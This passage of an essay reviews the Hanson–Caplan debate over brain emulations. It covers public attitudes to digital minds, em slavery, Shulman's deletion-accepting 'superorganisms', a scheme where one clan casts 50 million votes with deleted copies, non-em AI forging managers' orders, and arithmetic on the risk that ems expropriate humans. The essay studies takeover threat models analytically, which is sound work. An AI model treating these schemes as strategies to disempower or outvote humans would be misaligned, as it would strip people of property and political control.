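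Hanson took this to mean that people judge how human something is mainly by what it seems able to feel, and give little separate weight to what it is made of. He thought the robot scored low because it seemed to lack pain, desire and personality. Ems would be more articulate and expressive than most humans and could soon convince people that they had these traits. He offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that people would want to avoid hurting such characters if a similar survey included them.

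Caplan declined on Econlib. He gave little weight to any single paper on a strange topic, and he thought Hanson had misread this one. He also doubted that survey answers would predict behaviour, since most people who say they support vegetarianism eat meat. He preferred to bet that no country of more than 10 million people would give any AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States would not extend the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery, to AIs. Hanson would pay him at once, and Caplan would pay out if either happened while they were both alive.

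After reading the study itself, Caplan was even less impressed. He wrote on Econlib (2017) that the robot scored almost zero for Experience, below a dead body, while every living biological character scored at the midpoint or higher. He was now willing to bet up to $500 that an em would score below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a foetus scores about 0.5. Hanson didn't like that bet either, and they had not agreed on terms when Caplan wrote.

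The study can't settle their dispute, because its only robot was both a machine and a poor imitation of a person. The robot's low score fits both Caplan's view that people deny feelings to machines and Hanson's view that they deny feelings to things that don't act as if they have any. To test which view is right, researchers would need a character that is a machine but behaves exactly like a human. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argue that it was premature to conclude from the study that people think of mental life as having just two parts. Their objection matters less here, because Hanson and Caplan disagree about where people would place an em, regardless of how many scales are needed to describe a mind.

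A more recent online survey came closer to the missing test. Researchers asked about 400 Americans to imagine humans whose bodies and brains were simulated on a computer in exact detail, and told them that these digital humans could suffer as biological humans do. Participants then rated how bad it would be to harm one, on a scale where 100 meant as bad as harming a typical human. The average rating was 44, compared with 84 for a chimpanzee. Caplan was apparently right that many people would care less about ems than about some other mammals, although 44 is probably much higher than they would rate a videogame character.

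The participants also largely rejected what the researchers had told them, rating digital humans' capacity to suffer at 54 out of 100 and chimpanzees' at 87. Across the survey, each extra point in perceived capacity to suffer went with about 0.65 points more concern about harm. If that relationship is causal, believing that digital humans could suffer as much as chimpanzees would close about 22 points of the 40-point gap in concern. Doubt about whether digital humans can feel may therefore explain much of people's indifference, and ems could try to remove that doubt by talking to people. When a chatbot argued the digital humans' case over four short exchanges, the average rating for harm rose from 44 to 57, though some participants may only have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

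The survey recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared 1,510 Americans from Prolific with a more representative sample of 1,099 and found that the Prolific group had less moral concern for AI, even after controlling for demographic differences. If the same pattern holds for digital humans, the general public might care somewhat more about them than the 44 suggests.

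Many people dislike the technology itself. The Sentience Institute reports that 59% of Americans oppose uploading human minds to computers, based on a representative survey of 1,099 adults conducted between May and July 2023 (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, 2023). *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a study of 1,007 people, found that approval was lowest among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their existence mattered. Someone with those beliefs might regard the em of a dead relative as an impostor. But people can oppose a technology and still love someone who used it, just as many parents who objected to IVF loved the grandchildren born through it.

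Thornton and her colleagues led 128 people through the stories of two fictional uploads and asked them to rank 13 attractions of uploading. Being there for loved ones after death came first with 165 points, well ahead of greater happiness with 98, and instant communication with other uploads came last with 11. But most participants expected to be troubled by no longer being strictly human, and only a minority saw life as an upload as a direct continuation of their old one. The study was small and had no control group. Its findings also concern people who might upload for personal reasons, whereas Hanson's ems would mostly be copied from people whom employers wanted for their productivity.

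Family relationships might go better than these surveys suggest, because rating a hypothetical digital human is different from getting a call from your daughter asking about your knee. Humans also have to be persuaded that ems can feel, but ems already know that humans can because they remember being human.

### Evidence from human groups

Social scientists have studied whether ties between groups prevent violence when one group could profit from attacking the other. None of this research concerns ems, but it helps show which kinds of ties prevent violence in such cases.

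The political scientist Ashutosh Varshney studied why riots between Hindus and Muslims broke out repeatedly in some Indian cities and rarely in others. With Steven Wilkinson, he compiled a record of the riots reported in the *Times of India* between 1950 and 1995. Eight cities with 18% of India's urban population accounted for about half of all deaths in urban riots. In *Ethnic Conflict and Civic Life* (2002), Varshney compared three riot-prone cities with three peaceful ones that had similar shares of Muslims. In peaceful Calicut, about 83% of people surveyed said that Hindus and Muslims often ate together, compared with 54% in riot-prone Aligarh. About 90% in Calicut said that their children played together, compared with 42% in Aligarh.

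Varshney found that everyday friendships between Hindus and Muslims helped prevent riots in Indian cities, but that organisations with members from both communities, such as business associations and trade unions, helped more, especially in large cities. Their members could quash false rumours and had a shared interest in keeping the peace. Three pairs of cities are a small sample, and riots also destroy friendships, so some of the ties may be a result of peace rather than a cause of it. If Varshney is right, an em's affection for its family would protect humans less than professional bodies, firms and political parties in which ems and humans work together. The ems in them would have to be slow, because a two-hour meeting would feel like nearly three months to an em running a thousand times faster than a human.

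In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013), the economist Saumitra Jha looked further back, to Indian towns that were ports for overseas trade in the Middle Ages. Muslims had advantages in Indian Ocean shipping that local Hindus couldn't easily copy or seize, so each community profited from the other. Jha found that these towns were about five times less prone to Hindu–Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950 than comparable towns, even though they were more mixed. They were still about half as prone between 1950 and 1995. European powers had ended Muslim dominance of the trade about two centuries before 1850, and Jha attributes the lasting peace to local institutions that had developed to support the trade.

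Encouragingly, this suggests that good relations can outlast the reason they began. Humans might be able to build institutions with the first ems while human work and capital are still valuable, and keep some of the benefit later. But the Muslim traders had something to offer that their neighbours couldn't get without them, and humans in Hanson's economy would soon have very little to offer that ems couldn't get elsewhere. Even if inherited tolerance lasted two centuries as ems experience time, at their typical speed that would be about ten weeks for humans.

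While both Indian studies are about groups that leave each other alone, the political scientist Robert Braun studied people who protected another group from a much stronger third party. Ems would have to do the same if a non-em AI threatened humans. For *Religious Minorities and Resistance to Genocide* (2016), Braun mapped 93% of the Jews in the Netherlands during the German occupation, along with the churches near their homes. Jews were more likely to escape deportation if they lived close to a church of the local religious minority, which was Catholic in mostly Protestant regions and Protestant in Catholic ones. Because the pattern held for both churches, the beliefs of either are unlikely to explain it. Braun argues that members of a minority feel more empathy with other threatened groups and have tight networks in which they can keep secrets. His later book *Protectors of Pluralism* (2019)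 extended the argument to Belgium.

By analogy, ems might be most willing to protect humans when ems are themselves a vulnerable minority, for example in a world dominated by non-em AI. If ems were the dominant group, as in Hanson's scenario, Braun's findings would give humans less reason to hope for their protection. The rescuers also saved individuals but did not stop the deportations, and about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands were murdered. Hiding people would be even less effective against AI taking their resources, because people in hiding still need food, water and a livable climate.

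## Which side ems would take in politics

The Dutch rescuers could act on their sympathies because they had their own homes, friends and money, all of which an em might lack. If the law treats an em as software, its owner decides where it runs and whom it talks to, and can delete it for disobeying. It can't vote, sue or join a party, and its owner gains any political influence it has.

### Property or persons

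In an exchange with Hanson in 2016, Caplan predicted that a large majority of ems would be "effectively slaves". He argued that humans will at first choose which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in, and could enslave them unless law or conscience prevented it. Slavery is most profitable when owners know how much their slaves can produce. As Caplan explained on Econlib (2016), an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90% of his workforce. An owner of ems could avoid this by running a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, seeing what they achieve and demanding the same of every other copy. Caplan thinks terror can motivate even complex work if workers can't quit, and he cites the Soviet scientists who built Stalin's nuclear weapons. He doesn't believe ems would be conscious, so he would consider this a great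 outcome.

Hanson saw no good reason to expect most ems to be slaves, though he did not claim that all would be free. In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, he treats slavery as a bundle of rights over a person's pain, actions and income. Owners tended to keep all these rights for work such as rowing galleys and picking cotton. In complex jobs, where motivation matters more, they often let slaves make more decisions and keep some earnings. Most em jobs will be complex, so Hanson expects employers to do about as well with free workers who are in debt. One of his readers added that an em earning barely more than its hardware costs has little left for an owner to take. If the surplus is 0.1% of the em's costs and monitoring the em costs the same amount, the owner gains nothing.

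History supports Hanson less than he first suggested. He wrote that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and put their share at about 10% in the Roman Empire and the American South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) called this review of the literature "a bit too quick" and some of its statements wrong. The American figure of 10% was for the whole United States, according to a follow-up comment on Overcoming Bias. In the slave states, the share was about a third in 1860, so full control of workers was profitable on a large scale where the work suited it.

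Hanson also expects the first scans to destroy the brain, and the first originals to be highly paid volunteers in a world that forbids slavery. In *Caplan Debate Status* he points out that these people must either expect decent treatment as ems or die against their will. This makes slavery unlikely at the start, but it protects later ems much less. Hanson concedes that attitudes may change, and that if the law did allow slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill the slave sector. One reader on Overcoming Bias expected the parents and grandchildren of ems to support their rights, though they would be a small lobby if there were only a few hundred originals.

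The law might also give rights to only some ems. In *Tool Vs. Companion Digital Minds*, Hanson predicts separate rules for digital minds that people use as tools and those they keep as companions, much as the law now separates livestock from pets. If lawmakers divided ems this way, an em that lived with its family might have rights while the ems that ran the power stations had none. The companion ems would then have more reason to help humans than the tool ems, but less power to do it.

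### Docile ems

Caplan thinks employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. He concluded on Econlib that ems would therefore "pose no serious threat to mankind even in the long-run".

Hanson doubts that employers want docile people. He found no data on whether buyers paid more for docile slaves. Personality researchers associate docility with being agreeable, which helps in most jobs, but even more strongly with being neurotic, which hurts. However, em employers can be choosier than today's employers, who have to fill millions of posts from the people available, because they need very few originals to copy. If one in a thousand of the million most productive people were exceptionally docile, there would still be 1,000 of them, which matches the number of clans that Hanson expects to earn most of the wages.

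Selecting ems for docility would make them less dangerous to humans but also less useful as defenders. An em that never disobeys wouldn't join a plot to seize human land, but it would obey an order to clear a town of its residents. A cautious employer would avoid copying an em that risks its job to protect its mother.

Docile ems would instead add to the power of whoever gives them orders. While humans give the orders, this enormous loyal workforce could greatly help them against non-em AI. But humans might not stay in charge for long. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that an owner who checks on em workers once a day would leave them unsupervised for three or four of their own years, like the crews of the longest sea voyages a few centuries ago. Em managers would make most decisions, and McCluskey thought it unclear whether they would act as if they cared about humans.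 A non-em AI that could forge the managers' orders would control the whole workforce.

Filling an economy with ems chosen because they won't object to bad treatment also raises a moral problem. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that AI development should avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. Choosing ems this way might reduce the threat to humanity by making the mistreatment worse.

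### Ems that accept deletion

An em could also be obedient to its own clan instead of an employer. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that competition would favour clans with such obedient members. He calls these clans *superorganisms*, meaning groups of related ems who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, usually by accepting deletion.

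The first advantage is that a clan could use copies of an em at its best, since people work much better at some times than at others. The clan could save the em's state when it was rested and focused, then start a copy from that state for each short task. It would delete the copy afterward to free the hardware for another. Shulman estimates that this might raise output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Ems that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape.

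Deletion also makes it cheaper to improve ems. A clan could teach a million copies or alter their software, each in a different way, and keep only the best. Many of the altered copies would probably be impaired or mentally ill. A superorganism could profit from its improved worker without patents, because its members would refrain from making so many copies that wages collapsed, whereas self-interested copies would multiply and undercut each other. When most ems earn just enough to pay for their hardware, a modest advantage is enough to outbid rivals for it. Shulman therefore expects superorganisms to become the majority in an unregulated market.

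He thinks some people alive today already have suitable beliefs. Someone who cares about psychological continuity might regard being deleted and replaced by a copy made last night as no worse than forgetting an evening out. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept death for a cause. A soldier who would die for her country once might do it a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life's projects.

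Superorganisms matter politically because of their saved states. A clan could test copies of one em in staged situations, inspect its software and learn exactly what it is loyal to. It could then staff an army or a police force with billions of copies, replacing each after a short period of work so that none had time to change its mind. Shulman notes that such a force could watch every resident of a country, and could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. An em clan's respect for humans' property, or its contempt for humans, could therefore last as long as the clan kept using the same saved state.

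### War and inspection

Shulman illustrates the difference deletion makes with two powers that have weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Individuals who care about their own lives would face a 90% chance of death, so they would have a strong reason not to attack. A superorganism could treat the loss as ordinary deletion and use what it won to build hardware for new copies. At Hanson's rate of one doubling a month, the surviving tenth would regain its full numbers in a little over three months.

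A superorganism that sided with biological humans might be willing to fight when self-interested ems would surrender. It might also accept a war in which nine-tenths of the humans on its side died. Biological humans have no copies, so they would need the superorganism to value their lives much more than those of its own members.

Saved states could also help rivals keep the peace. Suppose two governments, each staffed by a different superorganism, agree to ban a dangerous technology but don't trust each other. Shulman proposes that each contribute copies to joint inspection teams. The teams would run inside open-source software that protected them from tampering, and all the inspectors would see the same sensor feeds. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently, but their messages would have to be short and public so that nobody could smuggle out secrets. The governments would regularly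 return the inspectors to their saved states to make them forget anything useful for an attack.

Humans could not join such a team, because nobody can reset a human brain and because ems might think a thousand times faster. Humans would need an em clan they trusted to represent them. If teams like this also inspected non-em AI, representing humans might be one of the most useful things friendly ems could do.

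Shulman sees superorganisms as having two opposite effects on existential risk, the risk that intelligent life from Earth is destroyed or permanently loses most of its potential. They make it easier for a single power to control the world. This raises the risk that a power with terrible values takes over for good, but lowers the risk from unrestrained competition, in which clans keep making risky changes to their minds until nothing that people value is left. He doesn't say which effect is larger. He advises selecting, testing and cultivating the first ems carefully, since later ones may inherit their character.

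### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to achieve and that ems could coordinate well enough without them. Successful species and organisations often achieve a lot of loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones. A firm's employees share more values than a nation's citizens do. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly.

Hanson thinks values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind. As copies adapt to different circumstances, their values may change along with their skills, and detecting and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. He suspects that Shulman instead pictures a mind's values as a small file that a clan could easily install in every part of a large organisation.

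Replacing every copy from one saved state would prevent this, but Hanson expects it to slow innovation greatly. If one copy spends years designing turbines and another negotiating contracts, the clan may have no way to combine what they have learned in a single mind. It would have to use the em that is best on average, which may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Evolution has already adapted human minds to work in loyal teams, so selecting for extreme loyalty would probably make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly.

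Hanson argues that property, contracts and trade would secure most of the gains that Shulman describes. Before its creation, an em could agree to start life with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. People would have to accept this bargain peacefully, but they wouldn't have to be devoted to a clan. Ems would need property rights anyway to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and extending those rights to dealings within a clan would take little extra effort. Hanson grants that copies of the same highly trained worker would coordinate somewhat better than strangers, but he sees no reason to expect this to unify a civilisation.

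The two men disagree less about deletion than this suggests, since most ems in Hanson's scenario are also short-lived. They differ over whether such ems would be loyal to a clan or just keep to a deal. Hanson's objection about innovation is convincing for jobs where workers must keep learning. It is weaker for guarding a building, inspecting a laboratory or voting as instructed, where a saved state might stay useful for a long time. A clan could therefore have many specialists who disagree about politics and still have a uniform police force.

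### A few blocs or many clans

If Shulman is right, the fate of humans could depend on what a handful of saved ems thought of them. Humans could try to make sure those ems were sympathetic, and they could rely heavily on a promise from a bloc that never changed its mind. But if the bloc decided to exclude humans, they would find no opposition within it to appeal to. If Hanson is right, there would be far too many clans for humans to befriend each one. Humans would need general rules that most clans wanted for their own reasons, which is how shared law is supposed to protect them.

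Having many em clans rather than a few blocs is safer if most ems are well disposed towards humans and more dangerous if most are not. In an invented example, a majority of equally strong groups can take everything humans own, and each group independently has a 20% chance of wanting to. The chance of a hostile majority is about 6% with five blocs and practically zero with 1,000 clans. If each group's chance is 60% instead, humans have about a 32% chance of being spared with five blocs, but a hostile majority is almost certain with 1,000 clans. Real clans would influence each other, which would make a thousand of them behave more like a few blocs.

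### One clan, fifty million votes

Elections depend on nobody being able to manufacture voters. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds became an enormous supermajority, democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including over welfare payments and the system of property rights. They expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, countries would change their constitutions to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones".

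Suppose a country has 50 million human voters and a law that gives every em one vote. A clan owns enough hardware to run 70 ems at once at 1,000 times human speed. The polls are open for 12 hours, which is 720,000 subjective minutes at that speed. If a copy takes one subjective minute to vote, and the clan then deletes it and starts another, the clan can cast 720,000 votes with the hardware for one em. With the hardware for all 70, it casts 50.4 million votes, enough to outvote all the humans.

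The scheme requires ems that accept deletion after a minute, so it would suit a superorganism. Lawmakers could block it by making new voters wait a year. The clan would then have to keep more than 50 million copies running for that year, but it could run them at human speed. If hardware costs are proportional to speed, that would cost about as much as running 50,000 typical ems, which a large clan could easily afford.

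Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their own vote with the copies. A clan of 50 million would then have one vote, and all the ems copied from 1,000 originals would have 1,000 votes between them, so humans would keep control of parliament. But ems would do nearly all the work, and each would have almost no say. A superorganism might not care, because its members would all vote the same way, but ems that saw themselves as separate people would have a serious grievance. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some digital minds may differ enough from humans to justify different treatment, and that this justification doesn't apply to brain emulations.

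They also suggest limiting the number of copies, for example by issuing permits or by requiring anyone who makes a copy to put down a deposit that covers its needs. Another suggestion is to create a large majority of contented digital minds that want to preserve human rights and privileges. They discuss at length whether it would be wrong to design the preferences of machines built from scratch, which this would require. With ems, people could partly achieve the same result by choosing originals who already believed that humans should keep what they own, though the ems would have to go on believing it after their own experiences.

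### When granting rights displaces humans

Humans could lose control by giving it up voluntarily, at least at first. People might come to believe that ems, and other digital minds that want to run their own lives, deserve freedom. If people then granted these minds wages, property and the vote, humans could find themselves a small minority in a society they no longer govern. Courts might begin the transfer by interpreting existing personhood laws to cover ems before any parliament had debated the question.

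The new majority could have ordinary human values and still decide that biological humans use too many resources. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. A government that tried to do the most good with scarce energy would then favour digital minds. Even an equal basic income could leave humans destitute, because a rapidly growing population of digital minds would reduce each share until it was too small for a human to live on.

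Humans might reason the same way in the ems' position. If it cost a trillion dollars to give one member of some small group a good life, many people would want to spend the money on others, and some might favour letting the group die out. Ems could reach that conclusion about humans without hating them, although ems who felt they owed something to their ancestors or respected existing property rights might resist it.

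If the economy grew enough, digital minds could make humans well off by giving them a tiny share of it. Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise in which humans get 0.01% and digital minds get the rest. This is almost as good for the digital minds as getting everything, and Shulman and Bostrom think it could be over 90% as good for humans as getting everything, because the economy would be so much larger. But if humans owned the whole economy at the start, it would have to grow ten-thousandfold before 0.01% was worth as much as they had originally. With monthly doublings this would take a little over 13 months, and humans would need a much larger share until then.

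Hanson agrees in a later Overcoming Bias post that the cultures of free digital minds would quickly dominate the world, but he finds it inexplicable that people expect these minds to exterminate humans soon. One commenter pointed out that farmers did not exterminate all foragers. Another reader answered that foragers survived mainly on land that farmers couldn't easily reach or didn't want. This comparison is worrying because humans live on some of the most convenient land.

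Free ems might stay poor, since an employer can replace strikers with copies of a worker who won't strike. Equal votes could therefore give ems political power long before they had much economic power, and if they controlled a parliament, they might first target the large fortunes of people who do no work. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by initially treating ems like foreign residents, with secure property, contracts and protection from deletion but without equal votes, though an em that remembers being a citizen may not accept this for long.

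Humans and digital minds could also have separate governments, with humans ruling the Earth and digital minds ruling elsewhere. Neither group could then outvote the other. But this is close to banishing ems to space, which Hanson advised against.

### With humans, with other AI, or divided

Free ems would have good reasons to side with humans against non-em AI. They would compete with it for jobs, and if they lost those jobs, they would depend on secure property as much as humans do. Both groups might also want the law to treat every mind that came from a human brain as a person. Ems would be few at first and would need human voters to grant them rights, so an alliance might begin with ems offering political support in return for those rights.

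Ems also have interests in common with non-em AI. Both need chips, electricity and cooling, and neither needs farmland or clean air, so they could vote together to turn fields into power stations. If humans owned both, they would also share a grievance, and ems would find it hard to refuse an AI that offered them freedom. An AI made of fixed copies might keep that promise as reliably as an em clan would. In a 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman argued that the pressures towards superorganisms apply to intelligent programs in general. But ems would have to consider that, after humans had lost, the AI would still want more chips, including the ones ems were using.

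Ems with many different interests would probably take different sides. Ems owned by humans or companies would have to follow their owners. Retired ems would want secure savings, while ems that built power stations would want cheap land. Clans whose work became more valuable alongside non-em AI would tend to favour it, and clans that it replaced would oppose it. The thousand or so competing clans in Hanson's economy seem more likely to divide than to take one side. In Shulman's, each bloc would stay united, and a few decisions could determine which side the ems took.

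How much a divided em population helped humans would depend on the voting rules. As an illustration, suppose non-em AI holds 45 seats in a 100-seat assembly, ems hold 45 and humans hold 10. If every member votes and a simple majority can take human property, the AI needs 6 em votes. It needs 22 if the law requires a two-thirds majority, and 30 if it requires three-quarters. Under the three-quarters rule, humans could block the law with the support of 16 em members, though whether the losing side would obey any vote is a separate question. Humans would have the best chance of writing a supermajority requirement into the constitution while they still held most of the seats.

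## How em speed affects how long the protection lasts

A constitution that humans wrote while they still held most of the seats would have to last a very long time by em standards. At 1,000 times human speed, an em lives through a thousand years in one calendar year. In his review for Econlib, Caplan argued that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%, because ems live through millennia in that time. The humans who saw the em era begin would also see ems turn on them "with fire and blood". Caplan was describing what he thought followed from Hanson's picture of ems. He doesn't expect it to happen, because he thinks ems would be docile.

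### Where the 40% comes from

If every generation has the same chance h of taking human property, whatever earlier generations did, the chance that n generations in a row leave it alone is (1 − h)^n. The chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − h)^n.

With h at 0.5%, this comes to 40% after about 102 generations. Caplan doesn't say how long a generation lasts, but if 102 of them fit in a thousand years, each lasts less than ten years. At 25 years each, 102 generations would take 2,550 years. That is closer to Hanson's account of the whole em era in the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, where a calendar year or two may seem like several millennia to typical ems.

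If the danger comes from new people taking charge, a more natural length for an em generation is the length of a career, which Hanson puts at a century. The 25-year figure is roughly the gap between human parents and their children, and most ems never grow up or raise a family. However, managers run faster than other ems. Hanson expects em speeds to cluster about a factor of eight apart, so managers one step above the typical em would run at about 8,000 times human speed and go through 80 successive careers in a calendar year.

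| Assumption, with h at 0.5% | Generations per calendar year | Risk over one year | Risk over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan's 40% | 102 | 40% | 64% |
| 25-year generations at 1,000 times human speed | 40 | 18% | 33% |
| Century-long careers at 1,000 times human speed | 10 | 5% | 10% |
| Century-long careers at 8,000 times human speed | 80 | 33% | 55% |

Caplan's 40% is therefore too high for typical ems but not far off for their managers. Even a 5% annual risk of expropriation would be serious if it continued. A 30-year-old human who hoped to live on her savings for another 50 years, or 500 em careers, would have only about an 8% chance of avoiding expropriation.

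To keep the total risk at 1% over 100 generations, h would have to be about 0.01%, a fiftieth of Caplan's figure. Nobody could show from experience that it was so low. Hanson compares humans to retired people, who have had national pensions for only five or six generations, since Germany introduced the first in 1889. To be 95% confident that h is below even 0.5%, you would need about 600 generations without an expropriation. That is 15,000 years at 25 years per generation, longer than people have farmed. Counting every country separately would give more data, but it would also include cases such as the German inflation of 1923, which wiped out the savings of many retired people. Caplan's 0.5% is an invented number, and the true figure could be far higher or lower.

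### Are the generations independent?

In the formula, every generation has the same risk, independent of earlier generations. But we don't know how dangerous ems would be, and much of the risk may depend on facts that are the same for every generation, such as which people became the originals.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that ems would never rob humans, and a 10% chance that they are a worse kind who have a 5% chance of doing so in each generation. The risk from the first generation is still 0.5%, as in Caplan's example. But over 102 generations the total risk is just under 10% instead of 40%, because there is a 90% chance that ems were never dangerous. After 40 peaceful generations, humans could also lower their estimate of the chance that ems are the worse kind from 10% to about 1.4%.

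Em generations would probably resemble each other more than human generations do. The same thousand or so clans would supply most of the workers in each generation, and *Introduction* describes clans coaching their members with lessons from the lives of millions of similar copies. A clan that left human property alone for 49 generations would probably do so again in the fiftieth if its circumstances hadn't changed.

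But a long peaceful record would be weak evidence about the next generation if ems suddenly became much better at coordinating, because they might then be able to rob humans without starting a fight among themselves. The AXRP interview with Assadi discusses such step changes in coordination ability. Generations can also depend on each other in a harmful way. One might tax human land a little, and the next might cite that tax as a precedent for a larger one. Repeated increases could leave humans with nothing even if no single generation expropriated them.

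### Subjective time or calendar time

Caplan's calculation also holds only if the danger builds up in subjective time. This is plausible if the danger is political, since plotters need time to talk and persuade, and fast ems can do a lot of both in a calendar week. It is less plausible if the danger comes from upheaval in the world around the ems.

In his TED talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson estimates that the em economy would grow about a hundred times faster than ours, while typical ems would run a thousand times faster than we do. To ems, their world would therefore seem to change more slowly than ours does to us. If their economy doubled every month, it would grow by about 23% in 25 subjective years, whereas ours, which now doubles every 15 years or so, more than triples in 25 years. If people turn on their neighbours mainly when their world changes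 quickly, em generations might be calmer than human ones.

Hanson says that a year or two of the em era would bring roughly as much change as a century or two at our pace. If the risk depends on the amount of change, and a 25-year generation at our pace carries a 0.5% risk, then a calendar year of the em era would carry a risk of about 2%, because it would contain four generations of change.

Resource expansion also depends on calendar time, but this is less reassuring. Ems would want land for power stations once the economy was big enough to need them, however many em careers had passed by then. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow about as much in the twelfth month as in the previous eleven combined. Most of the pressure on human land would therefore come near the end of the year, and a long peace before then would be weak evidence of safety.

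The risk also depends on how long the em era lasts. Hanson's estimate of a year or two rests partly on his finding that the economy doubled between seven and ten times in each of the foraging, farming and industrial eras. If the em economy doubles every month, ten doublings take ten months. If it doubled only once a year but ems still ran at 1,000 times human speed, ten doublings would take ten years, long enough for 100 century-long careers. At Caplan's 0.5%, the chance of expropriation would then be 39%. At twice today's growth rate, which would already amaze Caplan, ten doublings would take about 75 years and the risk would be about 98%. If Caplan is right about growth, his objection to Hanson's hope becomes much stronger.

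### Slowing em politics down

While humans still own most of the economy, they could try to tie em politics to calendar time by insisting that any law affecting titles to property pass twice, a calendar month apart. A typical em would experience 83 years between the two votes, as if an American law passed in 2026 also needed the approval of the Congress of 2109.

If each vote independently had a 0.5% chance of going against humans, both would go against them once in 40,000 attempts. The real protection would be much weaker, because the same clans would vote both times and the first majority could choose its successors. The rule also wouldn't stop anyone ready to use force. But it would give human owners a month to object, hire lawyers or sell. Without it, they might learn of the law only after it had passed.

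Human judges would slow things down even more. An eight-hour hearing would last about 11 months for a typical em, and a two-week trial about 38 years. No em firm could wait that long to settle an unpaid bill, so ems would set up their own fast courts, and humans would lose the protection of shared courts. It might be better for everyone to use fast courts, with a slow final appeal only when someone could lose land or shares because of a change in the law.

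Retired ems experience time at closer to the human rate, and they would soon be numerous. Suppose the number of ems starting a career doubles every month, and every em works for a subjective century and then retires permanently. No ems would be retired for the first five weeks, but within a few months retired ems would make up about 43% of this population, which excludes short-lived copies and ems that choose to end. An em that planned to spend 50 calendar years in retirement would need 500 careers to pass peacefully, as the 30-year-old human would. If both would lose their property under the same law, the em has as much reason as she does to want h far below 0.5%.

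But retired ems might have little say. In the TED talk, Hanson compares them to ghosts, who don't know much and "can't influence much". He also thinks one vote per em wouldn't work, but that weighting votes by speed might. Under that system, a retired em running at human speed would have a thousandth of a typical worker's vote, so the 43% would cast less than 0.1% of the votes. If biological humans voted on the same terms, all eight billion would have as many votes as eight million typical ems.

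Working ems close to retirement would be much better allies, because they would still vote at full weight while expecting to depend on their savings. But unlike a human, an em that distrusts the future can spend its savings on a fast retirement and live another subjective century in five weeks. This uses the same total computing as living that century slowly, although the em gives up most of the growth on its investments. The less ems trusted their institutions, the more of them would choose a fast retirement, and the fewer would have a reason to care whether property was still safe ten years later.

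### Gratitude and value drift

The first ems would remember human childhoods and might feel they owed humans something. Skenazy (2016) reports in *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?* that Caplan, debating Hanson in October 2016, granted that the first five generations of ems might happily keep humans around out of "residual gratitude". If ems ran a thousand times faster than humans, five 25-year generations would pass in about six and a half weeks.

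If gratitude fades, h starts low and rises. Suppose it is 0.01% for the first generation and rises by 0.01 percentage points with each generation after that. The total risk is only about 0.15% over the first five generations, but it reaches 41% over 102 generations, almost the same as Caplan's. Humans could easily mistake the lack of trouble early on for proof that the arrangement worked.

Competition could change ems' values faster than forgetting does. In his 1994 essay, Hanson suggested that fast and cheap copying might once again make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force. Suppose 1% of ems don't care about human property, and this helps them win contracts, so their numbers grow 5% faster per generation than those of other ems. They would make up about 7% of ems after 40 generations and 57% after 100, without anyone changing their mind. Saved states could prevent this within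 a clan that kept using them, but not across a market where such clans lost business to others.

Institutions might also get stronger with age. Each generation that respects human titles gives lenders more reason to accept them as security, so more ems have something to lose if the titles are voided. If the risk were 0.5% for the first generation, half that for the second, a third for the third and so on, the total over 102 generations would be only about 2.6%. Hanson expects ems to be older on average than people today, and therefore to prefer peace to excitement and commit less crime, which might help. But legal systems may grow inflexible with age, as he expects em minds to do, so a property code that had worked for a thousand subjective years might fail badly when something new happened.

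### What Hanson said in reply

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he had offered only a reasonable hope, for an era of a year or two, and no guarantee of what would follow. He didn't dispute Caplan's arithmetic or suggest a different value for h.

Caplan wasn't satisfied and wrote in a rejoinder on Econlib, "Never mind 'guarantees.'" His argument implied that humans were likely to be wiped out within a year, and he asked Hanson whether it was wrong and, if so, why. Hanson's reply doesn't indicate how much hope is reasonable, since it fits a 5% risk as well as a 40% one.

 

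Caplan overstated his own result, though, by calling a 40% chance "likely". At his rate, the risk would pass 50% only after about 16 months. He also moved from expropriation to extinction without explaining the step. Ems could take humans' property but leave them alive, with housing and a small allowance.

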